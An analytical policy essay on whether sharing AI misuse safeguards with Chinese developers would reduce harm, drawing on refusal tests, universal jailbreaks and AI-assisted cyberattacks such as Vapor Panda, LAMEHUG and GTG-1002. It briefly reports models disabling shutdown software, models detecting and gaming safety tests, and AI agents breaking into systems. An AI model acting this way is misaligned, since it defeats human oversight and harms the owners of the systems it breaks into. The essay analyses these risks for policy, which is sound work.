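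A crude estimate of a model's usefulness to an attacker is its ExploitBench score multiplied by the share of requests it answers. Kimi K3 answers every request, so its result is 32.2. An American model with a score of 76.2 is less useful than that only if its safeguards stop more than 58 percent of attempts. Kimi K3 can't build the hardest exploits at all, so an American model whose safeguards let through even a few requests for them is more dangerous at that level. The quality of American safeguards therefore matters as much as the absence of Chinese ones, and it varies. According to the Next Web article, Far.ai, another non-profit organisation, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (ones that work for many different requests) against two closed American models, Grok 4.5 from xAI and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google.

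The Decoder suggests that American filters may also have limited Kimi K3's cyber ability. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of training the model on the output of Fable, an Anthropic model. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so that output would contain little on the subject. Kratsios speaks for a government that competes with China, and the lag in cyber skill could have other causes, but the idea fits the gap between Kimi K3's strong general scores and its weak cyber scores.

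The limited ability of Chinese models offers less protection in biology. DeepSeek's R1 model scored 38.6 percent on a virology test where the human average was 22.6 percent, according to the summary in *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), the Chinese news site Huxiu's translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. If Chinese models know this much, as ChinaTalk's comparison of biological knowledge also suggests, then whether a user gets an answer depends mostly on whether the model refuses, and biology is the field where GLM-5.2 refused much less often than the American models.

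Chinese models' weaker ability also limits misuse only temporarily. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. UK AISI doesn't know whether open models will catch up as quickly with the jump that closed models made in April 2026. The models rarely refused tasks during the tests, and when DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally did, the evaluators asked again a few times.

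### Who ran the tests, and what Chinese evaluators found

CAISI has a stake in these results. President Trump's AI Action Plan instructs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek evaluation as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". He concluded that relying on foreign AI is dangerous, which is also an argument for buying American. In an August commentary, CNAS (2026) makes similar use of CAISI's five reports, calling the safeguards on Chinese models "consistently weak" and urging the United States to take "direct action to degrade China's AI developers".

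There are reasons not to discount CAISI's figures too heavily. It reported that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious cyber requests and was probably the best open-weight model available, and neither finding helps Lutnick's case. It also checked that it was running the model properly by first reproducing some of Z.ai's own test scores. UK AISI, which has less of a commercial interest, found Chinese models just as compliant in cyber tasks. If CAISI's position affects its work, it more likely affects what it chooses to test than the figures it reports. A comparison of GLM-5.2 with an American open-weight model would have been easy to add, but less flattering to the United States.

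Chinese editors have mainly attacked the motive behind the report. In their introduction to the translation on Huxiu, which first appeared in the journal *Wenhua Zongheng*, they describe the alleged security threats as a way of lobbying the American state to suppress China and ask readers to read the report critically. They don't dispute the jailbreak figures. CNAS had argued in June that Americans should judge the risk by what Chinese systems can do, however far behind they are, and the editors read that as confrontation rather than as a point about safety.

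Concordia AI, an evaluator in China, runs what it calls the country's first platform for monitoring catastrophic risks from AI, covering models by 15 developers around the world. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 on safeguards in the third quarter of 2025. Google's models, which the platform also tracks, did not. An organisation outside the US government thus found the same two American companies in front as CAISI had. By May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter was reporting that misuse safeguards had improved, while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

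The state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) has run a safety benchmark since April 2024. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* says the benchmark stands out among Chinese evaluations because it is updated regularly and gets companies to take part through an industry alliance.

The most detailed public test of a single Chinese model by a Chinese group came in October 2026, when Fangcun AI, a Beijing organisation whose core members come from Tsinghua University, put DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through 34 evaluations. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model did better than earlier V4 models, including in tests that gave it access to dangerous tools. Most of the evaluations tested whether an agent obeys its user, so only a little of this work bears on misuse. In 39 percent of one set of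 tests, for example, the model disabled the software that was about to shut it down, but this fell to 2 percent when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says that the model came close to leading closed models in several areas, and quotes Fangcun's chief executive as saying that the problems are common to large models, not specific to DeepSeek.

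Developers' own tests can't fill the gap, because Chinese companies publish few of them. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and September 15, 2026. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to 31 of them, and only nine had one by the day of release. The companies may have run tests privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. The count shows that outsiders can check little, but it gives little evidence of how strong the safeguards are.

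Some models can tell when they are being tested, which affects every figure in this section. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research, a research lab, found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in June 2026. A model that behaves better under observation will refuse more in a test than in use. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within months. If so, test awareness may explain part of the American lead in 2025 and part of the Chinese improvement since, but nobody has measured how much of either it explains.

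### A gap between countries or between kinds of release

Chinese developers publish their weights more often than American developers do, so it is hard to tell from the data whether a gap in safeguards comes from the country or the release type. Comparing American and Chinese open-weight models would separate the two. If release type explained the whole gap, the American models would do about as badly as the Chinese ones.

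CAISI made something like that comparison once, in September 2025, when its four American models included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. NIST reported that the American reference models answered 8 percent of the requests, but it gave no separate figure for gpt-oss. If the 8 percent is a plain average of all four, gpt-oss answered at most 32 percent, and only if the other three refused everything. If Ticong's range of 5 to 12 percent covers each model separately, gpt-oss answered at most 12 percent. DeepSeek's best model answered 94 percent under the same conditions, so being open-weight explains little of the gap. OpenAI seems to have trained its open model to refuse far better than DeepSeek trained its own.

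This is one American company's model, tested in 2025, and CAISI didn't repeat the comparison with GLM-5.2. Differences within each country also suggest that safeguards vary more by developer than by country. GLM-5.2 refused biological questions more often than DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 did. Grok and Gemini had hundreds of universal jailbreaks, while the Claude and GPT families led Concordia's ranking. The "American safeguards" in the CAISI figures are those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

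Nationality still plays a part through the law. Graham Webster of Stanford, cited in the Next Web article, notes that Chinese rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of the Communist Party talking points put to it in Chinese, and with 7 percent in English. This is consistent with developers putting effort into what the state checks. If that is right, some of the weakness on weapons questions comes from what the law requires of Chinese companies rather than from a lack of technical ability. Companies can also change their practices. In August 2026, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai held back the weights of its next model for two weeks of safety evaluation with selected security partners.

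How well the safeguards work also depends on the attacker's skill. For someone who sends requests to an unmodified model, protection varies by developer, and OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss, was among the safer ones. For someone who can remove the refusal training from a downloaded copy, the developer's country makes no difference, and gpt-oss offers no more protection than GLM-5.2. The differences that matter then are whether a model's weights are public and how much it can do without safeguards.

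So the first premise holds, but in a narrower form than its supporters usually claim. In mid-2026, the public versions of the leading American models refused harmful requests more reliably than Chinese models run from downloaded weights. The lead was clear in biology but less clear in cyber, where GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests. CAISI's tests can't show how much of that lead comes from refusal training and how much from filters, though inferences about gpt-oss suggest that training accounted for some of it in 2025.

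## Who is harmed when a rival's model is misused

The second premise is that harm from poorly guarded models reaches third parties and the state that shares its safeguards. As the worked example showed, the case for sharing depends heavily on how that harm is divided.

Almost all the documented cases are cyberattacks. Security companies and government response teams investigate these attacks and publish their findings, usually saying who they think was responsible and sometimes naming the model.

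### Chinese hackers using a Chinese model

Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes a hacking campaign that CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported on October 29, 2026. Over 11 days from October 17, a group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda and links to China attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries with a tool called ARTEX. A Chinese engineer wrote ARTEX for penetration testing, in which security staff attack their own systems to find weak points. ARTEX has no model of its own, so it connects to a language model, lets that model run commands, and divides the work among several agents. Vapor Panda ran it mostly on DeepSeek, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify.

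The targets included foreign ministries in Latin America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East. CrowdStrike's report, quoted in The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026), also counts 19 American organisations in the pharmaceutical, semiconductor, defence, nuclear and financial sectors.

It is less clear how many of the 200 suffered any harm. CrowdStrike confirmed that the hackers got into nine organisations, installed a backdoor and carried on working there. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), a little-known outlet's summary of reporting by CyberScoop, gives an estimate of about 140, which includes organisations where CrowdStrike saw signs of a successful break-in but has only moderate confidence that one happened. Nine is therefore the safer number to use when adding up the harm.

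One of the break-ins was at a Greek government body that CrowdStrike didn't name. The human operator gave the agent a file taken from the body's mail server in 2022, which contained login keys that probably nobody had changed since. The agent used the keys to forge an administrator's credentials and read people's mail. It found the settings for remote access in one user's sent messages and combined them with another key, which the operator said came from a 2024 leak, to reach the internal network. In December, Ta Nea's *Vapor Panda* (2026) reported that Chinese hackers had broken into the Greek foreign ministry's system for unclassified messages, probably in the same attack. The ministry found out only after another country asked a security company to look into a problem of its own.

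People chose the targets in this campaign and stepped in at decision points, while the model chose the commands and tried another route when one failed. The model mainly added speed. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, told CyberScoop that a hacker typing commands typically enters up to 40 an hour, and that the number could exceed 1,500 with ARTEX.

### A criminal and the South Korean banks

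A few weeks earlier, somebody had used ARTEX to steal data from South Korean financial firms. The targets included at least nine banks. Shinhan Bank reported a breach affecting 25,000 people, and Yegaram Savings Bank reported one affecting 40,000. CrowdStrike thinks, with moderate confidence, that the attacker was a Chinese speaker who wanted money. *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that personal details in the attacker's files point to a 26-year-old in Guangdong province. A man who answered the phone number in CrowdStrike's report said he knew nothing about it.

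Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) reports that ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the model that Fangcun AI tested. The attacker also used the Chinese model GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In one session the attacker asked for help finding Telegram groups that buy and sell stolen Korean data. CrowdStrike says the request went to Claude, but Claude Code can run on other companies' models, so it is hard to be sure which model answered.

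This case fits the second premise better than Vapor Panda does, because the attacker seems to have been a private criminal, the main model came from the rival, and the victims lived in a third country. An American model and an American program also played a part, which shows how mixed the tools can be.

### A Chinese model, Russian hackers and Ukrainian victims

In July 2025, Ukraine's Computer Emergency Response Team, CERT-UA, found malware that it named LAMEHUG. Security Affairs' *LameHug* (2025) describes how the attackers emailed it to government officials from a hacked account, inside a file disguised as a ministry document. Once running, LAMEHUG sent written descriptions of tasks to Qwen 2.5-Coder, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Alibaba, and the model turned them into commands that searched the computer and collected data. MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a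 widely used catalogue of hacking methods, calls it the first known malware to build a language model directly into an attack.

CERT-UA linked the LameHug malware to APT28, a Russian state hacking group, with medium confidence. Mishcon de Reya's *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025) points out that CERT-UA didn't explain why. CrowdStrike later made the same connection in its *2026 Global Threat Report*. If CERT-UA and CrowdStrike are right, a Russian group used a Chinese model against Ukraine, and no Chinese or American organisation was a target.

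The attack clearly crossed borders, but the model contributed little to it. Malware authors can write commands for searching a computer into the program in advance, and many do. A request for such commands also looks like ordinary system administration, so even a model with excellent refusal training would probably have answered it. The attackers reached Qwen through the servers of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models, so Hugging Face was in a better position than Alibaba to notice the requests and cut them off.

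### American models used abroad

Misuse of American models also harms people in other countries. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group it labelled GTG-1002 had used Claude Code to target about 30 organisations worldwide. Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that the group manipulated the tool into carrying out attacks itself instead of just giving advice. The targets were in technology, finance and government, according to BISI's *AI in State-Directed Influence*, and SOCRadar's *Rise of the AI-Driven Espionage Engine* says that only a few of the break-ins succeeded.

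Anthropic's models were among the best guarded in the previous section's comparisons, and the group still got past their safeguards. Better safeguards on Chinese models would have made no difference to this attack, because the attackers weren't using one.

Hacking groups have also used American models against South Korea. Genians' *AI-Driven Deepfake-Based Military ID Forgery APT Campaign* (2025) describes a state-sponsored group that used ChatGPT to make fake military ID cards for phishing emails. The Asia Business Daily (2026) reports that Famous Chollima, a North Korean group, often uses ChatGPT and Gemini, and that its activity doubled in 2025. CrowdStrike has found the same group using AI to create fake job applicants and keep the jobs they get.

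Some cross-border harm from American AI involved no malicious user. Australia said in September 2026 that an autonomous OpenAI agent had broken into a government health statistics portal in June. Misuse safeguards target malicious users, so they would do little to prevent accidents like this one. But a Chinese official told that poorly controlled Chinese models endanger the world can fairly cite the incident.

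| Case | Main models | Attacker | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMEHUG, July 2025 | Qwen (Chinese) | APT28, Russia (medium confidence) | Ukrainian officials |
| Fake military cards, July 2025 | ChatGPT (American) | a state-sponsored group | a South Korean defence-related body |
| GTG-1002, September 2025 | Claude (American) | Chinese state-backed group | about 30 organisations worldwide |
| South Korean banks, September to October 2026 | DeepSeek and GLM (Chinese), Grok (American) | suspected criminal in China | at least nine banks |
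| Vapor Panda, October 2026 | DeepSeek (Chinese), one unidentified | group linked to China | over 200 organisations, at least 19 of them American |

### Whether the attacks would have happened anyway

A sceptic can say that these hackers didn't need the rival's model. Vapor Panda had been spying for years before it used AI. The Greek body didn't change its keys after somebody stole them, and a patient person could have used them by hand. Meyers says much the same in Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*. He says AI makes existing methods faster and lets hackers use them on more targets, without necessarily creating new methods. Kaspersky, a security company that studied a similar campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America, found that only familiar kinds of attack reached the victims' computers.

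The sceptic is probably right about most single break-ins but wrong about the total. Suppose a group has enough staff to attack 20 organisations at a time, and an AI tool lets the same staff attack 200. Each attack may be one that the group could have made without AI, but it couldn't have made all 200 at once. CrowdStrike saw about 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in October by the time it reported on Vapor Panda. (Some of that increase may come from CrowdStrike looking harder for them.)

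A sceptic could also accept that AI made the difference but argue that another model would have worked as well. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that ARTEX's documentation suggests it can connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and to any service that uses OpenAI's programming interface. The bank attacker used models from both countries, so DeepSeek wasn't the only option. The next section covers how easily attackers switch.

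An open-weight model has two advantages for a hacker over a hosted one, lower cost and more privacy. The planning agents in a single Vapor Panda break-in read about 1.4 billion tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes, and Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the group may have saved a lot of money by running models on its own machines. Anthropic could investigate GTG-1002 because the group's requests passed through Anthropic's servers. If a group runs DeepSeek on its own machines, the developer can't see its requests, and someone else has to find the attack from the victims' side or from the hackers' mistakes.

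So the rival's model caused only part of the harm from these attacks. Its share is the extra attacks that AI made possible, minus those the hackers would have carried out with another model. Nobody has measured either number. That share is probably close to zero for LAMEHUG, but for Vapor Panda it could be most of the campaign if the group really depended on a cheap, private model.

### When the rival's government wants the attack

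A company that sells a poorly guarded chatbot doesn't want anyone to use it to attack a hospital, but a rival's government may want espionage to succeed. CrowdStrike describes Vapor Panda as working for a state, and Microsoft says the same of Storm-0940, a Chinese group that used ARTEX against hundreds of organisations that autumn. The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected Microsoft's allegations and said that China opposes hacking (Singh, 2026, *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally*).

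In Grieco's formula, a state would benefit greatly if sharing a safeguard stopped its rival's spies. Suppose the spies would otherwise steal secrets, lowering the sharing state's payoff by 5 units and raising the rival's by 5. Preventing the theft would raise the sharing state's payoff by 5 and lower the rival's by 5. With k = 1, the sharing state's U would rise by 15, three times what it would have lost to the theft. But the rival's government would be 5 units worse off, so it has good reason to make sure that its own hackers keep an unguarded model.

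A shared safeguard might still slow down hackers linked to the state. Vapor Panda used a model that anyone can download, so these groups don't always have a special model. If DeepSeek had removed hacking knowledge from its public model, Vapor Panda would have had a worse tool, at least until it found another. But a government that wanted a better tool for its spies could ask the laboratory for one.

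Sharing safeguards with a rival helps mainly by stopping criminals and hackers who work for other countries, because the rival has less reason to protect them than its own services. A government estimating the benefits of sharing should therefore count only a small fraction of the harm from attacks by the rival's own services.

### Biological harm

The claim that weak safeguards cause harm across borders is easiest to accept for biological misuse, because an infectious disease can spread far beyond the place where an attacker releases it. A pandemic would reach both the sharing state and its rival, whereas a cyberattack that steals files mostly hurts their owners. The first cities infected would have the least warning, and poorer countries would probably wait longest for vaccines.

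A pandemic is close to the row in the worked example where sharing spares both states the same amount of harm. The danger of a pandemic is therefore more likely to persuade a government to share safeguards if it thinks mainly about its own losses than if it thinks mainly about the gap between itself and its rival.

It is less clear that AI models make such an attack more likely. The best experimental evidence is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, published in February 2026. They gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Some participants could use AI models from mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. The main measure was whether participants completed the core of the process, and 5.2 percent of the group with AI did so, compared with 6.6 percent of the other group. If the groups were about the same size, those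 figures represent four people and five people.

With only four and five successes in the two groups, a standard statistical calculation is consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate to about a fifth to AI nearly tripling it. The group with AI also did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. The results suggest that mid-2025 models didn't turn novices into virus-makers but may have helped them a little.

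The trial doesn't settle the question for a government deciding in late 2026. Its models are more than a year old, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with newer ones. Trained biologists might gain more than novices, because they already have the manual skills and may lack only a piece of knowledge. DeepSeek R1 scored well above the human average on a written virology test, as the previous section mentioned, but that test doesn't measure whether someone can keep cells alive in a dish. The trial also compared having a model with not having one, while a government judging safeguards would want to compare a model that refuses dangerous questions with one that answers them.

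Some people in the rival's industry expect the danger to grow. Yao Shunyu, the chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent, said that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological abilities, would reach the point where people could do harm with them (Ding and Anderson, Bloomberg, November 2026).

For now, the biological part of the argument depends mostly on a small probability of an enormous loss. That can be a good reason to act, but the probability is a guess, and two reasonable officials could differ on it by a factor of ten.

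### Does the sharing state suffer more than its rival?

If the United States is the sharing state and China the rival, most victims have been third parties. Vapor Panda's campaign hit about nine foreign organisations for every American one. The ratio may be somewhat lower, because the group also attacked American think tanks and at least one American telecom company that may not be among the 19. The worked example assumed that third parties suffer only twice as much harm as the sharing state. However, a break-in at an American chip or defence company may cost more than several at small ministries, and none of the reports estimate the cost of the damage.

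Other evidence suggests that hackers are particularly interested in American targets. CoinGeek's *Chinese hackers top threat to AI, IP tech firms* (2026) cites a CrowdStrike estimate that North American companies took 45 percent of the hands-on attacks on the technology sector in the year to March 2026. The figure includes attacks that didn't use AI, and the United States has many of the industry's richest targets. One of the costliest recent attacks hit the American software company ConnectWise, which took several cloud services offline in October. The hackers tried to break into the systems of more than 2,250 customers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026) reports that Storm-0940 was responsible and used ARTEX. Microsoft didn't say which model ARTEX ran on, so the case is evidence that AI agents harm American companies, but not that Chinese models do.

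Apart from attacks by Chinese state groups, there is almost no documented harm to Americans from Chinese models. The remaining documented harm is to Ukrainian officials and customers of South Korean banks. This harm affects the United States indirectly, because both countries matter to it and South Korea is an ally. Criminals have probably hit American companies in the same way. Google's threat researchers have seen extortion gangs use ARTEX since late August, though iTnews names neither the victims nor the models.

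The evidence of harm inside China is even thinner. CyberInsider describes a hacking campaign, documented by the security company Cisco Talos, whose targets included organisations in China, Brazil, Bolivia, Canada and Vietnam, but doesn't name the model the hackers used. Attacks on Chinese organisations could be going unrecorded. CrowdStrike mostly sees attacks where its customers have installed its software, and few of those customers are likely to be in China. Victims can also miss an attack, as the Greek ministry did.

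On this evidence, the United States probably suffers more from cyber misuse of Chinese models than China does, which strengthens the case for sharing. But most of the documented American losses come from Chinese state groups, and shared safeguards are least likely to prevent their attacks. The second premise is better supported for third parties than for the sharing state.

China's behaviour suggests its government sees some risk to itself. According to Ding and Anderson, the commerce ministry proposed in October to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Tencent and Moonshot have since released models with weaker hacking abilities, and Alibaba kept the weights of its latest main Qwen model private. Charles Li, an analyst at the security company TeamT5, thinks Beijing increasingly sees these abilities as strategic assets, which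 would explain why it wants to control who gets them abroad.

A ban on exporting Chinese models would change who is harmed. It would protect some third parties by making new models harder to get for groups outside China, such as APT28. Hackers inside China could still use the models, and nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. If the ban works, a larger share of the remaining harm will come from people in China, including those who work for the state.

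## How much misuse shared safeguards research could prevent

A government that hands over its safeguards research benefits only if the research stops some of the attacks that would otherwise happen. The third premise is that the prevented share, f, is large. This is probably the weakest of the five premises, because three things have to go right at once:

f = a × s × (1 − r)

Here a is the chance that the rival's developers adopt the method because the other state shared it, and s is the share of misuse the safeguard still stops after they adopt it. Of the people it stops, r is the share who will switch to an equally capable model without safeguards.

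Suppose misuse of the rival's models would cause 100 units of harm, and take the invented values a = 0.6, s = 0.5 and r = 0.6. On average, the adopted safeguard applies to 60 units and blocks 30 of them. Misusers still cause 18 of those 30 by switching models, so sharing averts 12 units and f is 0.12. In the earlier worked example, even a government with no interest in the gap needed an f of 0.20.

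Perfecting one of the three factors helps less than one might expect:

| Change to the example | f |
|---|---|
| None | 0.12 |
| The rival is certain to adopt the method (a = 1) | 0.20 |
| The safeguard never fails (s = 1) | 0.24 |
| Nobody switches models (r = 0) | 0.30 |
| The rival is certain to adopt it and nobody switches | 0.50 |

A government also has to measure r among the people the safeguard stops, because they may differ from everyone else. Suppose novices and skilled attackers each cause half the harm, and the safeguard stops every novice but no skilled attacker, so s is 0.5. If refused, a fifth of the novices and all the skilled attackers would switch models. The safeguard never stops the skilled attackers, so only the novices' r of 0.2 counts, and f is 0.24. Averaging over both groups would give r = 0.6 and f = 0.12, as before, which understates f. If skilled attackers caused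 three-quarters of the harm, s would fall to 0.25 and, with r still 0.2, f would be 0.12.

### Which safeguards survive a download

As the first section showed, misuse filters and account monitors don't prevent misuse of a downloaded copy. UK AISI adds that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses the option to use these safeguards, because it can't withdraw the copies. So s is close to zero for a shared filter wherever attackers run the model themselves.

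Shared safeguards could still prevent some misuse of open-weight models, because many people use these models through companies that host them, as the hackers behind the LAMEHUG malware did, and a host can run a filter. If 30 percent of misuse passed through hosts that ran the shared filter, and the filter stopped half of it, s, the share of misuse prevented, would be 0.15. But a sharing state can ask its own companies to run the filter without giving the rival anything. Z.ai, for example, offers its models through Amazon Web Services, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*.

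Filters are more useful to a developer that keeps its weights private, although sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still get past safeguards about half the time. Developers therefore combine safeguards from training, deployment and monitoring, a strategy the *International AI Safety Report* calls defence in depth. If two safeguards each stopped half of all attempts independently, together they would stop three-quarters. The real gain is probably smaller, because an attacker who can beat one safeguard is more likely than average to beat the other.

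Refusal training changes the model itself, so it remains when developers release the weights. But RAND researchers found in 2026 that removing the safeguards from open-weight models was trivial and cheap. Refusal training may still deter people who lack the skill or patience to look for an altered copy. Steph Guerra, who led the study, thinks model safeguards might stop a lone actor but won't slow down a state with a bioweapons programme. Developers want safeguards that resist tampering, but she isn't sure anyone will manage to build them.

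| Safeguard | On the developer's own service | On a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse filter | Works, with gaps | Absent, unless a host adds one |
| Account monitoring | Works, with gaps | Absent, unless a host adds it |
| Refusal training | Works, with gaps | Easy to remove |
| Removing dangerous training data | Works, if the model can't look the material up | Works until someone retrains the model |

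Removing dangerous material from the training data gives longer-lasting protection, because an attacker then needs data, computing power and some skill to teach the model something it never learned. In the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues described earlier, this removal made a model over ten times more resistant to hostile retraining. UK AISI rates the choice of training data as one of the two most important techniques for managing the risk of open-weight models, along with audits that give the auditor full access to the model, though it calls these ratings its technical researchers' best guess.

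Data filters are also easy to reuse. OpenAI reused the filters it had built for an earlier model, GPT-4o, to remove hazardous material on biology and related weapons from the training data for its open-weight model gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) adds that OpenAI also roughly halved the data it used from several biology datasets. Sharing such a filter with another company should be about as easy as reusing it in a new model, although the filter can reveal what its makers consider dangerous.

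### What data filtering did to a Chinese model

The newest evidence on data filtering comes from China, where Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about three trillion parameters, in October 2026. According to The News' *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot removed material on hacking from the text it used in the middle stage of training and from the practice tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. It kept the general coding material.

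Moonshot then compared the filtered model with a similar version trained without these measures. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the filtered model scored 81.0 percent and the unfiltered one 90.5 percent. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that nobody has independently verified the scores, and that K3.1 Pro still did better than the model it replaced.

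Filtering removed 9.5 of the unfiltered model's 90.5 points, or about a tenth, so s is roughly 0.1 for this safeguard if the test resembles real attacks. It could be higher if the lost tenth includes the hardest and most damaging attacks. It could also be lower, because the scores are for the model as released, and an attacker might recover some of the lost ability by retraining a copy on hacking material.

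The small effect isn't surprising in cyber. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as writing a good one, so a developer that wants to sell a coding assistant can't remove everything a hacker would use. Harmful knowledge is easier to separate out in biology, since a chatbot can help nearly all its customers without knowing how to enhance a virus. Moonshot's result is therefore a poor guide to what a biological data filter could do.

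Filtering biological training data also has limits. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Black and colleagues (2025) later trained it further on sequences from 110 harmful viruses that infect humans and recovered part of the ability that filtering had removed. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that such filtering slows or deters attackers but does not stop them, at least when the model is open-weight and the missing data is public.

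Attackers may also find it easier to get the skill that retraining requires. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns that AI agents may help users restore abilities that a developer filtered out, or find other tools that do the same job. An attacker could use one model without safeguards to restore another's filtered abilities. Data filters would then become less effective as agents improve, unless the agents refused to help.

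Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety organisation Fangcun AI, says that removing hacking material from training strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness but is "not perfect". It is probably the best safeguard a state can share for an open-weight model.

### Why one unguarded model can undo the rest

The economist Jack Hirshleifer explained the problem behind r in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). He imagined a low-lying island divided into slices like a cake. Each owner builds the stretch of sea wall along their own slice. A flood comes in over the lowest stretch and covers the whole island, so the protection everybody gets is the height of the lowest wall:

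X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Here X is the island's protection and each x is the height of one owner's wall. For most public goods, economists add up the contributions instead. If ten people each give a pound to a lifeboat fund, the fund has ten pounds, and it loses the same amount whichever donor fails to give. On Hirshleifer's island, if one wall is a metre lower than the rest, the extra metre on the other walls adds no protection.

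When attackers can choose freely among equally capable AI models, they will use the one with the weakest safeguards, however good the others are.

This reasoning gives one argument for sharing: an owner whose wall is already the highest gains nothing by raising it further, but gains a lot by helping the neighbour with the lowest wall to raise it. Likewise, another year of American work on safeguards for domestic models may protect Americans less than sharing last year's work with a Chinese laboratory.

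Sharing safeguards with one developer does little good if people can misuse equally capable models from others with weak safeguards. Suppose four Chinese developers publish equally capable models, and each adopts a shared safeguard with a probability of 0.6, independently of the others. The chance that all four adopt it is 0.6 to the fourth power, or about 13 percent. Even with a probability of 0.9 each, the chance is only about 66 percent. A state that shares safeguards and wants r to be low therefore needs nearly every leading open-weight developer to adopt them, including those in its own country.

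Real attackers are less mobile than the seawater in the island example. Some will give up after a refusal, and others won't know which model to try next. The island is the extreme case, where r is 1, and r would be 0 if everyone stayed with their first model.

Some evidence shows people switching between models, though mostly people with good intentions. When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyse the malicious code with American commercial models, but they refused some of the requests. Hugging Face then used a Chinese open-weight model (Hall, 2026, *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*). If defenders can switch after a refusal, attackers can too. The attacker in the South Korean bank case had already used several models from two countries.

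There are plenty of models to switch to. Hall cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight in August 2026. For this reason, Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that restrictions on American developers would stop malicious people elsewhere from getting similar capabilities. His argument applies equally to a safeguard that only one Chinese developer adopts.

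### How far behind the next unguarded model is

An attacker who switches to a worse model loses some capability, so r depends on which models count as equally capable. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that leading open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. UK AISI gives the network result less weight because it had fewer networks than tasks.

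The estimate covers only hacking. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be similar in general ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which suggests a lag of about six months.

A government judging a shared safeguard needs to know how far the best guarded Chinese model is ahead of the best unguarded one. On UK AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a closed model from February 2026, and DeepSeek V4 Pro about as well as one from November 2025. As a rough estimate, if Z.ai had guarded GLM-5.2 perfectly and DeepSeek had left its model unguarded, a refused attacker could have switched to a model about three months behind.

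The switch would also have saved money. UK AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long attempt on a simulated network would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But DeepSeek's model did worse on the networks than a closed model that hadn't been at the cyber frontier even when it came out. The loss from switching would have been more serious for long attacks.

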